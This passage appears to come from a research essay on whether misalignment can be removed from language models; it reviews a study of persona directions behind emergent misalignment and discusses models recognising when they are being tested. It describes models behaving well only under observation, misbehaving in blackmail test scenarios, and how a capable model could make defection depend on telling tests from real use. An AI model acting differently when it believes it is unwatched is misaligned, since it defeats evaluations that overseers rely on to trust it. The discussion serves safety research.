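*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the most direct test of removal, though on only one 14-billion-parameter model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model processed the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The differences between its activations in the two cases defined a small set of directions. Adding these directions to the untouched model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

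When Nadaf removed the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have blocked more than the broad misalignment. Removing the directions after fine-tuning instead eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment.

Three edits to the weights did not remove the misalignment. After one edit, Nadaf added the persona directions back in increasing doses, and the edited model began to favour misaligned answers at the same dose as the unedited one. A prompt that acted as a trigger also made the edited model favour such answers again. The edits may have missed their target, because they overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as random edits would. Nadaf also did not try editing the weight directions where fine-tuning had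 concentrated its changes.

These results make a general payload plausible, but they don't yet give a developer a good way to remove one from a finished model. The most effective intervention has to begin before the model becomes misaligned, when the developer may have no reason to suspect anything.

### When the condition is "this is a test"

A model that behaves well only while people are watching needs some way to detect when they are. A model that turned bad by itself would therefore probably need to recognise when it is being tested, and researchers can study that ability in models without a backdoor.

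In 2025, Anthropic suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content". According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, these features had grown stronger during training, and they became active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. With the features suppressed, the model mentioned the possibility of a test much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%, according to one second-hand account.

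The suppression does the reverse of cutting out a trigger circuit, because it pushes the condition towards "not a test". This makes tests more informative by helping to show how the model might behave when it believes that its actions are real. As a permanent repair, the suppression could make the model behave worse, because it weakens whatever good behaviour depends on the model suspecting a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model for Anthropic, could not rule out that awareness of the tests partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

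The rise in misbehaviour could have occurred even if the model had not been hiding bad intentions. Features for suspicious content presumably also help a model recognise fraud or manipulation. With them suppressed, it may go along with a harmful scenario because it no longer notices that something is wrong.

Newer models have made the problem harder to avoid. Software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card in which Anthropic declines to report full results for three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. The model often said it suspected a test, and Anthropic expected that it also suspected one when it did not say so. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic reports that the model voices such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal representations also appear to largely distinguish tests from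 real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

If Sonnet 5 can already distinguish tests from real use, a model like it would not need a new detector to defect. It would only need to make harmful behaviour depend on a distinction it already represents, much as Gaperon's triggers use existing language circuits. Removing that distinction would be difficult because a model also needs it for ordinary tasks, such as telling fiction from fact or a practice exercise from a live system, and the clues that expose a test overlap with those that expose a scam. Even if an engineer suppressed the features that represent a test, a capable model could still work out from clues in the prompt whether it was being tested.

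A developer could try the opposite and make the model treat every situation as a test. A little of this has some merit. Anthropic argues in its system card for Sonnet 4.5, quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, that if a real case seems outlandish, it is safer for the model to doubt it than to play along with something harmful. But a model that assumed every emergency was a test might fail to help in a real one, or take risks because it believed nothing was at stake.

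The developer wants the model's good behaviour not to depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. A model can know that it is being tested and still be safe, provided that it behaves the same way when it is not. In a model with a separate check for tests, an engineer might be able to cut the link from that check to the harmful behaviour. In a planning model, however, the belief about being tested affects *p*, the estimated chance of getting away with defection, through the same reasoning that the model uses to predict everything else.
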